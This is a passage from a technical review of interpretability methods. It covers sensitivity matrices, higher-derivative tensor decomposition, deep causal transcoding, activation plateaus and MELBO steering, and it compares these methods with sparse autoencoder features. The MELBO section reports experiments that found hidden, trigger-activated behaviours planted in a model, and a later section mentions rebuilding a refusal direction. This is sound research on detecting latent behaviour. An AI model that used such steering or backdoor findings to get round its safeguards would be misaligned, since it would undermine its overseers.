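The squares add up to 1.5 in every direction, including those not in the table. The sensitivity matrix is therefore 1.5 times the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector and the eigendecomposition can't distinguish the three features. The sum of the fourth powers is also the same in every direction, but the sum of the sixth powers is larger along the features than between them.

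Raising the power a little above 2 can even make a search for the most sensitive direction choose the wrong one. With a power of 3, the sum is 1.25 on a feature and 1.30 midway between two, because the three lines are far from orthogonal. Features in a space with thousands of dimensions can be much closer to orthogonal, and then a power only slightly above 2, like the one Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in language models, can be enough to make the features the most sensitive directions.

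### Combining matrices from many inputs

One reply to this objection is that the sensitivity matrix changes with the input. If only one of the three features affected the output at each input, each matrix would have a single eigenvalue above zero, and its eigenvector would be that feature. Three inputs, one for each feature, would then be enough to find three features in two dimensions. Averaging the matrices before decomposing them would lose the features, because the average would be a multiple of the identity.

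More often, several features matter at once. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, and the matrices at two inputs are

G₁ = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ and G₂ = 3f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ

If f₁ is at 0 degrees and f₂ at 60, the stiffest direction is at 30 degrees for the first input and about 10 degrees for the second, so neither is a feature direction. But G₂ − G₁ is 2f₁f₁ᵀ, which contains only the first feature, and 3G₁ − G₂ is 2f₂f₂ᵀ, which contains only the second. A researcher can find these combinations without knowing the weights because, apart from their multiples, they are the only ones with rank one, meaning a single nonzero eigenvalue. Changing the units of the activations doesn't affect a matrix's rank, so the method also doesn't depend on the choice of units.

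This trick is a special case of a classical method called simultaneous diagonalisation. According to *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (2024), the method typically works when there are no more components than dimensions. The components don't have to be orthogonal.

Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, go well beyond that number. They study networks with one hidden layer, whose output is a sum of terms g(wⱼ · x + τⱼ), where wⱼ is the direction that neuron j reads and τⱼ is a constant. The Hessian of the output with respect to the input x is

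Σ g″(wⱼ · x + τⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

The input affects only the coefficients, so every Hessian is a mixture of the same rank-one matrices. To find the directions wⱼ, they take three steps:

1. Compute the Hessian at many random inputs.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the space of matrices that these Hessians span.
3. Start from a random unit vector u and adjust it until uuᵀ lies as nearly as possible within that space. Repeat from new starting points until all the neurons have turned up.

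They prove that this method can recover a number of neurons that grows almost as fast as the square of the input dimension. In an experiment with 50 input dimensions and 1,000 neurons, they recovered every direction in all ten runs, using about 3,900 Hessians and less than two minutes for this stage. A second network trained to imitate the first had not recovered the neurons after 50 minutes with any of the settings they tried.

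The limit for this approach is about half the square of the dimension, or 8.4 million directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Beyond it, the rank-one matrices span the space of symmetric matrices, so every direction passes the test in step 3. In a plane, three lines reach this limit.

This result is far from applying to a language model, since the proof assumes random weights, exact evaluations and a known number of neurons. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) shows that in networks with more layers, the Hessians at different inputs no longer share exactly the same rank-one matrices. Hessians at nearby inputs nearly share them, but these Hessians are also likely to be similar, which makes the features harder to separate.

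The sensitivity matrix G isn't this kind of Hessian either. If two features change the output in exactly the same way, G contains a single direction that mixes them, so there are no separate rank-one terms for the Fornasier method to find. Storing 65,536 matrices for a layer with 4,096 dimensions would also take about 2.2 terabytes, and computing each one in full takes thousands of backward passes.

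Another way to combine inputs is to assume that only a few components matter for each input. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, apply this idea to a network's weights. They compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the network's outputs on two inputs. They then learn directions in weight space such that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient.

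On a toy model with five features in two hidden dimensions, the method recovered all five directions almost perfectly. The five features use separate weights, so their directions don't overlap in the space where the method searches, which makes this result less impressive. But the method also worked well on toy models in which the weights do overlap. It must be trained on a set of inputs, so it is rather like a sparse autoencoder that learns from gradients instead of activations.

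### One matrix for every output

In some networks, researchers can get many matrices without using any inputs. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input x, so its output along any chosen direction is exactly xᵀQx, where the matrix Q depends only on the weights and that direction. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) computes the eigenvectors of Q for one output at a time. The eigenvectors for one output are orthogonal to each other but need not be orthogonal to those for another output, so together they could outnumber the dimensions.

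In a classifier of handwritten digits, many of the leading eigenvectors looked like a digit or part of one. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a small language model, the eigenvectors for the word "swim" were mostly interpretable, but the leading positive one responded both to phrases such as "love to" and to text about putting on clothes, presumably because "swim" can begin "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues warn that because the eigenvectors for one output are orthogonal, a single feature may be split among several of them.

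A later paper contains a good example of how eigenvectors can mix features. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, describe a circuit that detects phrases such as "not bad". It works roughly like the product ab, where a is the strength of a negation feature and b is the strength of a negative-sentiment feature. We can rewrite this product as

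ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

The eigenvectors of a product like this are the sum and the difference of the two features, with eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. In the real circuit, which the researchers say they picked by hand, the two eigenvalues largest in magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66. So even if negation and negative sentiment are orthogonal, neither is an eigenvector. The two leading eigenvectors predict the circuit's output fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the circuit is active, but a reader would still have to work out which features they combine. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the weights to remove the restriction to orthogonal directions.

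### What higher derivatives add

The other reply is to look beyond the Jacobian. Suppose that adding a vector θ to an activation changes a later layer by

Σ αᵢ σ(vᵢ · θ) uᵢ

where vᵢ is a direction that the network reads, uᵢ is the direction it writes to in response, αᵢ is a strength and σ is a nonlinear function. The Jacobian adds up one matrix for each pair, uᵢvᵢᵀ. The second derivatives form a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers that describes how each pair of input entries jointly affects each output entry. This tensor adds up terms in which vᵢ appears twice.

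The repetition matters because a matrix can be split into a sum of simple terms in many ways, but a tensor can often be split in only one. For example, suppose a step of length one has projections a and b onto two orthogonal features. Then a² + b² is 1 whatever the step's direction, so any other orthogonal pair would fit equally well. But a³ + b³ is 1 along either feature and only 0.71 halfway between them, which identifies the original pair. *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares* (Sharan and Valiant, 2017) notes that tensors have a unique decomposition under mild conditions, whereas matrices generally need an extra assumption such as orthogonality.

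Finding the features sometimes requires third derivatives. Suppose the three features in the plane write to three orthogonal output directions. Up to a constant, the squared length of the first-order response is then the sum of the squared projections onto the features. For the second-order response, it is the sum of their fourth powers, and for the third-order response, the sum of their sixth powers. The third derivatives reveal the three features, but the Jacobian and the second derivatives don't.

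With more dimensions, there is much more room. The table gives the approximate number of features that known methods can recover, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Derivatives | Number of features | For d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| First | d, if they are orthogonal | 4,096 |
| Second | d^1.5, if their directions are random | 260,000 |
| Third | d², under mild conditions | 17 million |

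The figure for second derivatives comes from *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2022). The algorithm is fast compared with others in the field, but its running time still grows as d^6.05, which is about 7 × 10²¹ steps for 4,096 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. The figure for third derivatives comes from an algorithm for fourth-order tensors in *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (2015).

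The higher derivatives also have to be nonzero. A network made only of linear maps and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Transformers have useful higher derivatives because attention and normalisation are smooth, and many models also use smooth activation functions.

### Deep causal transcoding

*Deep causal transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024) turned this idea into a practical method for language models. The method adds a vector θ at one layer and measures the average change in activations at a later layer, usually about ten layers on. It then fits the formula above to this change, using a small network with one hidden layer. Each direction vᵢ is a candidate feature, and the direction uᵢ shows its effect on the later layer.

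The method assumes that many important behaviours depend on simple circuits whose effects last across many layers. For example, a feature for French text might activate a later feature for replying in French. Mack and Turner use distant layers because less important effects tend to fade in the layers between.

They could have trained the small network on random choices of θ, but a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost orthogonal to every feature and would reveal very little. They instead match the derivatives of the real model at θ = 0. What this involves depends on the choice of σ:

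| σ(x) | What the method computes | When it provably finds the true features |
|---|---|---|
| x | Singular value decomposition of the Jacobian | If they are exactly orthogonal |
| x² | Decomposition of the second-derivative tensor | If they are nearly orthogonal |
| eˣ − 1 | Approximate match to derivatives of all orders | No known proof |

The linear version is essentially the calculation that Ramesh and colleagues used on GANs, and it has the same limit of d orthogonal directions.

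The quadratic version can tolerate some overlap between features because it squares the overlap. If two features have a dot product of 0.1, they interfere by 0.1 in the Jacobian but by only 0.01 in the second derivatives. Mack and Turner adapt Sharan and Valiant's algorithm, which improves all of its estimates together. In simpler versions of the algorithm, several estimates often converge to the same strong feature. Sharan and Valiant prevent this by making the estimates orthogonal before each update. The update can then make them non-orthogonal again, so the final directions don't have to be orthogonal.

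The guarantee for this algorithm covers only numbers of features that grow more slowly than the fourth root of d, which is 8 when d is 4,096. Sharan and Valiant believe this limit comes more from their method of proof than from the algorithm, which did much better in their experiments. No efficient algorithm is likely to work on every tensor, since the general problem is NP-hard.

The exponential version includes all orders because eˣ − 1 equals x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on. It also takes less compute than the quadratic version, because its main step is to calculate how far a step of length R along vᵢ moves the later layer in the direction uᵢ, which needs only ordinary forward and backward passes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it can learn 512 directions from one prompt in about 30 seconds.

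The Jacobian describes only local behaviour, but the exponential version can describe more because it runs the model at a distance R from the original activation. If R is very small, the Jacobian dominates and the features again have to be orthogonal. If R is too large, the higher-order terms may be mostly noise.

In Mack and Turner's experiments, steering directions from the higher-order versions generalised better to new prompts than those from the Jacobian. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses the method as one of its baselines, also describes the exponential version as the most effective.

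This fits the theory that orthogonality limits the Jacobian, but the exponential version, unlike the linear one, also uses steps of a realistic size, and that alone might produce better steering directions. These experiments also don't show that the method can find more features than dimensions. The 512 directions are far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical model of that size, and the algorithm's orthogonal step can't separate more than d directions at once. Mack and Turner consider this limit acceptable because a small set of prompts probably involves fewer than d important features.

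## What happens when the perturbation is not small?

Derivatives describe the effect of very small changes, but language models respond differently to larger ones. If an early activation moves steadily in some direction, the output often hardly changes at first and then changes suddenly. The range where the output hardly changes is called an activation plateau. A sensitivity matrix computed on a plateau can rank directions badly for steps that leave the plateau, so some researchers measure sensitivity with larger steps.

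### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus in GPT-2 Small. They ran the model on random ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation near the start of the model towards a random direction, without changing its length. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by about two thirds of its length. When they instead perturbed artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions started to change immediately.

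Real activations are therefore unusually resistant to random changes. Heimersheim warned that the explanation could be trivial, because the result strictly shows only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a mixture of real activations from two prompts. They shifted the mixture in small steps from one prompt's activation to the other's and measured how far the final activation moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very", the final activation stayed close to its starting point, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to the second prompt's result. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change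 was nearly steady.

They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In networks with random weights, the output changed almost in proportion to the mixture. The jump became sharper during training and was sharper in larger models. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) varied both the layer where they changed GPT-2 Large's activation and the layer where they measured the result. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with each additional layer between the two.

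A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let t be the position between two activations, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³, which moves it towards the nearer end. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005 over four layers. Points at 0.45 and 0.55 end up at 0.26 and 0.74. Each layer has a mild effect, but together they produce two flat regions with a steep boundary between them.

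In GPT-2 Large, this effect comes from the MLPs. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs fixed during the interpolation, but the curves hardly changed when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. A version of the model without LayerNorm had nearly the same plateaus, so normalisation isn't necessary for them.

### How a local measurement can mislead

Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the Jacobian of each MLP along the path. Its overall size was small on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary. A sensitivity matrix computed at a real activation therefore measures the model where it responds least.

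This would do no harm if every direction became more sensitive by the same factor at the edge of the plateau, because the ranking would stay the same. But suppose that a step of length s along direction A moves a later layer by 0.1s, while a step along direction B moves it by 0.01s up to a length of 5 and by an extra 2(s − 5) after that:

| Length of step | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
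| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.10 |

The eigenvalues of the local matrix JᵀJ are 0.01 for A and 0.0001 for B, so A looks 100 times as stiff as B. But at a perturbation length of 10, B has ten times the effect of A. The eigenvalues are correct, but they contain no information about the threshold.

Evidence suggests that real models have structure that a measurement at a single point misses. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around circles of constant length and measured how fast the output of one or more layers changed. They call a region where the output changes slowly a basin. They compared real activations with synthetic ones that had similar statistics, in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

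When a path through two real activations passed through several layers, there was usually a fast region, or barrier, between them, so each activation had its own basin. Two synthetic activations usually shared a basin. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a synthetic pair in 94% to more than 99% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of synthetic activation. The speed at the activation itself did not distinguish real from synthetic activations.

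This differs somewhat from the GPT-2 result, in which random activations had no plateau. The studies used different models and measured across different numbers of layers, which may explain the discrepancy. Neither study measured how often the ranking of directions changes between small and large steps, so it is unclear how common cases like A and B are.

### Error correction or general robustness?

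One explanation for plateaus is that a network computing in superposition has to suppress the interference between its features. If every layer added an error of 0.05 to a reading that should be 0 or 1, the errors could add up to 1 after 20 layers, making a present feature indistinguishable from an absent one.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can avoid this by including layers that correct the errors. With such layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width roughly d^1.5, even if the circuit has many layers. For a network of width 4,096, that is about 260,000 values at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof covers features that are either on or off.

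Two ReLUs are enough to show the idea. If x is a noisy reading of a feature, the function

2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75)

returns 0 for any reading below 0.25 and 1 for any reading above 0.75. A reading of 0.2 becomes 0, and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1.

Suppose many features are off and we push the activation by a distance s. If the whole push goes along one feature, its reading passes the threshold when s exceeds 0.25. If the push spreads equally over 100 orthogonal features, each reading is only s/10, so s has to exceed 2.5. A random push spreads over many features, so it has to be much larger than a push along a single feature to affect the model, and the search for features relies on this difference.

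But the same example shows a problem with using eigenvectors to find features. The function is flat at 0, so the derivative along every inactive feature is zero. With perfect error correction, the sensitivity matrix at a real activation would give no information about the features that are currently off. Real plateaus aren't perfectly flat, but the derivatives that remain may have little to do with the features.

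The other explanation is that training makes a model robust around the activations it usually encounters, whether or not the model uses superposition. Shinkle and Heimersheim cite earlier research showing that image classifiers are least sensitive near their training data and most sensitive near the boundaries between classes. If so, a plateau could exist without favouring particular features.

Most of the evidence so far fits both explanations. Either could produce plateaus that appear during training, become sharper in larger models and surround real activations more than random ones.

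A network that doesn't need superposition would be a better test of whether superposition explains the plateaus. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student thesis proposal, suggests looking for plateaus in image models, simple fully connected networks and networks trained to approximate ordinary functions. If they appear when the network has more dimensions than features, superposition can't be the whole explanation.

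Such a test has to measure how large and sharp the plateaus are. Nonaka defines a plateau as the connected region around an activation in which the output stays within some distance r of its original value. Any continuous network has a region like this, even with random weights, so finding one isn't enough.

Another test uses artificial activations built from a model's own features. If error correction restores feature readings to their proper values, these activations should have plateaus like those of real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tried this with SAE directions and found no such plateaus. This counts against error correction if the SAE directions are the model's features, but the result is much less informative if they aren't, or if the artificial activations combined them in unrealistic ways.

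This hypothesis is also easy to confuse with a different kind of correction, in which each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in five of seven model families. The two layers' contributions have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect develops during pretraining, but it is absent in GPT-2, which has clear plateaus, so it can't be what produces them there.

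The third way to separate the explanations is to compare how sensitive the model is to different directions. Error correction for superposition should make a model more sensitive to single features than to mixtures of them, while general robustness gives no obvious reason to expect this difference.

In an early experiment on GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later thought that most of this difference might come from how the random directions were chosen. The model was much less sensitive to directions drawn uniformly from the whole space than to directions drawn with the covariance of real activations, so almost any realistic direction can look special when compared with uniform ones.

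### MELBO

If small steps stay on the plateau, one solution is to search with larger ones. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind, usually abbreviated to MELBO. It looks for a vector θ of fixed length R that changes a later layer as much as possible. In its basic form, the problem is to maximise

Σₜ ‖zₜ(θ) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

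Here zₜ(θ) is the activation of token t at the later layer after we add θ at an earlier one. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a prompt, an early layer and a later layer, such as layers 6 and 10.
2. Start with a random vector of length R.
3. Use gradient ascent to increase the change at the later layer, keeping the length equal to R.
4. Repeat from other random starts. To get more varied results, keep each new vector at right angles to the earlier ones.

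When R is tiny, the best vector is the leading singular vector of the Jacobian. When R is larger, the gradient depends on the model's behaviour away from the original activation, so the search can find directions that have an effect only when the perturbation exceeds a threshold.

Mack and Turner's main evidence is that the vectors can reveal behaviour nobody specified in advance. They trained 32 vectors in Qwen-1.8B on a single arithmetic prompt, which the model had answered without showing any working. Seven of the vectors made it write out its reasoning, and one raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

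They also trained the base and chat versions of the model to respond strangely to problems containing certain numbers, with two triggers that each produced a different response. They then trained 100 vectors on a prompt without either trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced one of the hidden responses and two produced the other. In the chat version, the counts were two and one. Most of the other vectors only produced noisy versions of the normal working. The method failed to find a subtler hidden behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication.

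Mack and Turner argue that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be important, because later layers are evidently using it. One commenter on their post objected that the vectors may push a model into states that no text would produce, and so show what the model can be made to do rather than how it normally works. A reply pointed to the hidden responses, which the model had learned before anyone looked for them. Those responses are reasonable evidence that MELBO can find behaviour already in a model, but they don't show that each vector is a single feature.

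The results depend heavily on the vectors' length, R. If R is too small, the vectors do nothing interesting, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of the cases Mack and Turner tried, some intermediate length gave fluent but different text. Random vectors of that length usually just led the model to rephrase its original answer.

Another reader suggested that R should be just large enough to leave the plateau. The plateau may also explain why the leading eigenvectors Mack tried did nothing interesting at any size. A search based on derivatives at zero selects directions before any threshold has an effect, and lengthening the vectors afterwards doesn't correct that selection.

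Mack and Turner advise using a small perturbation length R to find the most important features, since a large R gives more varied but less meaningful results. Mack later reported a faster algorithm with a rule of thumb for choosing R.

A single step length may not suit every activation. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by moving each activation along a known language direction to the slowest point of the next basin. On web text, this left 6.6% of the predicted tokens in a language other than Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed step. This modest improvement suggests that the distance to the edge of a plateau varies enough between activations to affect steering.

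### Are single directions more sensitive than mixtures?

MELBO finds directions with large effects, but a mixture of two features could also have a large effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed an experiment to check whether a model is more sensitive to candidate features than to mixtures of them.

They rotate an activation a towards a direction d by an angle α:

a(α) = a cos α + ‖a‖ d sin α

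Here d has length one and is at right angles to a. The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so differences in length can't affect the comparison. For each pair of candidate directions, they take these steps:

1. Make the two directions orthogonal to the activation and to each other.
2. Rotate an activation at layer 2 towards each direction in turn, and measure how far the second-to-last layer moves. Take the median over 30 short prompts.
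3. Find the largest response for each direction, and set the threshold at half of the smaller one.
4. Record the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest angle at which the response exceeds the threshold.
5. Repeat this for mixtures, going gradually from only the first direction to only the second.

They then fit a curve to the points where the plateau breaks. Let x be the part of the movement along the first direction, measured as a fraction of what that direction needs to break the plateau alone, and let y be the same for the second direction. The curve is

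xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

This curve is a superellipse. When p = 2, it is a circle, so a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone. As p grows, the curve bulges towards a square. In the limit, a mixture breaks the plateau only if one part is large enough to do so alone. A quadratic response always has p = 2, so it can't favour more features than there are dimensions.

For an equal mixture, x and y are both 2^(−1/p), so the total movement is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as for a single direction. This factor is 1 when p is 2, about 1.12 when p is 3, and approaches about 1.41 as p grows.

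Their first example combined a wealth direction with a gender direction in Gemma-2-9B. The fitted exponent was 2.40, and the points were on average only 1.2% away from the curve. (They do find plateaus in this model, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception.)

The table gives results for six kinds of direction. The last column shows the extra movement needed for an equal mixture, calculated from the mean exponent.

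| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The 33 contrastive directions covered ten natural languages, nine programming languages and 14 concepts such as age and sentiment. The random differences are the most useful control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them like the contrastive directions, by averaging differences between real activations, but paired the prompts at random, so they have realistic covariance but no shared concept. Their exponent is close to 2, so covariance alone doesn't explain the higher exponents. This is a considerable improvement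 on the earlier GPT-2 comparison.

Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across various changes to the layers, threshold, input text and measure of response, including KL divergence.

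The difference between candidate features and controls is consistent but small. If a mixture requires only 6% more movement, the model is much closer to treating all directions alike than to having a separate threshold for each feature. The effect could be larger for mixtures of many features. If the same formula held for 100 equally weighted features, an exponent of 2.3 would mean 35% more movement, but the experiments mixed only two at a time.

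The evidence for MELBO is the weakest of the three, since its interval almost includes 2. This is a little disappointing for the original proposal, because MELBO is the only one of these methods that needs neither labelled prompts nor a large dataset.

The test also provides little evidence about closely related features. Forcing two overlapping directions to be orthogonal changes them, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left out the 210 of 528 contrastive pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.1 or more.

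An exponent above 2 also doesn't prove that the model is correcting errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus might reflect learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved, lower-dimensional surface where real activations lie. Another possibility, based on the basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe, is that a concept direction leads straight into a neighbouring basin, while a mixture of two concepts points between basins and has to go further to reach one. The experiment does show that the model responds differently to concept directions than to their mixtures.

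### A toy model with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried their test on a small network whose features are known. The network, which Dmitry Vaintrob proposed in 2026, receives a list of 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 numbers. Two of the numbers are 1 and the rest are 0, before random noise is added to each. The network has to remove the noise using only 1,024 hidden neurons, so it must handle 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons.

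For the true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest when the network had the most features per neuron. It fell towards 2 as the directions moved away from the true features. In one example, the plateau ended at a distance of 4.1 to 4.3 along each of two features, 4.7 along an equal mixture of them, and 5.9 along a typical random direction.

In the toy model, a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true feature, an angle of 37 degrees, had an exponent of only 2.3 to 2.6. The exponents in language models may be low because contrastive directions are also imperfect versions of the real features. If so, the real features would have higher exponents.

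The exponents in the toy model depend on its design. Its neurons suppress small signals by design because they use tanh³, which is very flat near zero, so an input of 0.1 gives an output of about 0.001. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also set the network's connections at random and adjusted only two overall scales, without ordinary training. They put little weight on the exact exponents and treat the experiment mainly as a check on their method.

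The toy model is also an easier case than a language model because each feature is a separate entry in the input. The features are therefore exactly orthogonal where the researchers perturb them, and superposition occurs only in the hidden neurons. In a language model, the features probably already overlap in the residual stream. The experiment shows that the method can recognise true features under favourable conditions, but not that it works equally well when the features overlap.

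### Testing a direction and finding one

The exponent separates candidate features from controls, so one could look for features by searching for the directions with the highest exponent. This would need no labels and only a few inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried it, but found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They describe the experiments as preliminary and give no details. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

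The calculation measures each direction relative to its own breaking point, so the exponent doesn't depend on how large a perturbation it takes to reach that point. Even two directions that matter only after an enormous perturbation could therefore have a high exponent. The exponent also describes a pair of directions, so a high value doesn't show that either of them has a meaning.

Individual neurons could cause the same problem. Suppose two ReLU neurons each stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. The directions that drive these neurons have separate thresholds, so the boundary is nearly square and the exponent is very high. This would be true even if each neuron responded to a mix of unrelated things.

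A measurement that works well as a test can also work badly as a target for a search. The contrastive directions were already likely to be meaningful, because people had built them from prompts that differed in one concept. A search considers an enormous number of directions, and few of them are features. Even if only a tiny share of the others have high exponents for some other reason, an optimiser can find them.

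A researcher could test how serious this problem is by searching the toy model for high exponents and comparing the results with the known features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest this experiment but have not reported it. If the search failed there too, researchers would need to combine the exponent with another requirement, such as a large effect at a realistic step size or a consistent meaning across prompts.

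Until then, the exponent is more useful for rejecting candidate features than for confirming them. If true features must have an exponent above 2, a set of directions whose exponents average 2.03 is unlikely to consist mostly of features. The leading principal components fail this test, even though they account for more of the variation in the activations than any other directions.

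## How do sensitive directions compare with sparse autoencoder features?

SAE directions are usually easier to interpret than stiff directions, and an SAE can find many more directions than a layer has dimensions. But the directions it finds depend on its training text and even on its random starting weights, and in some tests models respond to them no more strongly than to random directions. So we can't judge stiff directions just by checking whether an SAE finds the same ones.

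### Different data and different seeds

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is a good test for an SAE because its effect on a model is already known. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild this direction from a few SAE features in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. SAEs trained on web text couldn't do it. Their most relevant feature was coarse and steered the model less well than the original direction. An SAE trained on chat data did better at both rebuilding the direction and steering. The model was the same each time, so the failure came from the SAEs' training text. The experiment covered only one direction in one small model.

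An SAE's features can change even if its data stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave their SAEs the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

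By this standard, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30%. The shared features can't be coincidences, since random directions in such large spaces are almost orthogonal. But even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

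Features without a match in another SAE can still be interpretable. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

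How much two SAEs' features overlap depends on the type and size of the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs with the older L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier work on smaller L1 SAEs had found that more than 90% of features were shared in GPT-2. Larger dictionaries had less overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and matched features across them, this time comparing only decoder directions. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

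Removing the stable features also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. They did this to make the comparison fair, because the unstable features were active less than half as often. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

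The unstable features from different runs pointed in different directions but spanned much the same subspace. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues behave similarly. Both methods may therefore find a subspace reliably but divide it into directions somewhat arbitrarily.

A sensitivity matrix doesn't have a random seed, but calculations with it can still be hard to reproduce. Picozzi computed steering directions (not eigenvectors) from a stabilised inverse of G in both 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. For two Pythia models, the cosine between the 16-bit and 32-bit directions was only 0.06 to 0.54.

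Comparing directions also leaves out what the features do. Two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of features in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from one layer and compared the change in the model's output with the change from removing the feature's partner in another SAE. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

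Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners or when the second SAE had random decoder directions. So independently trained SAEs often find features with the same function, but the wide range makes it risky to assume this for any particular SAE.

### Features of untrained networks

We also can't decide which SAE features are real by how easy they are to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs for trained Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with SAEs for the same models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of each feature based on example texts, then judged whether highlighted words in other texts fitted the explanation.

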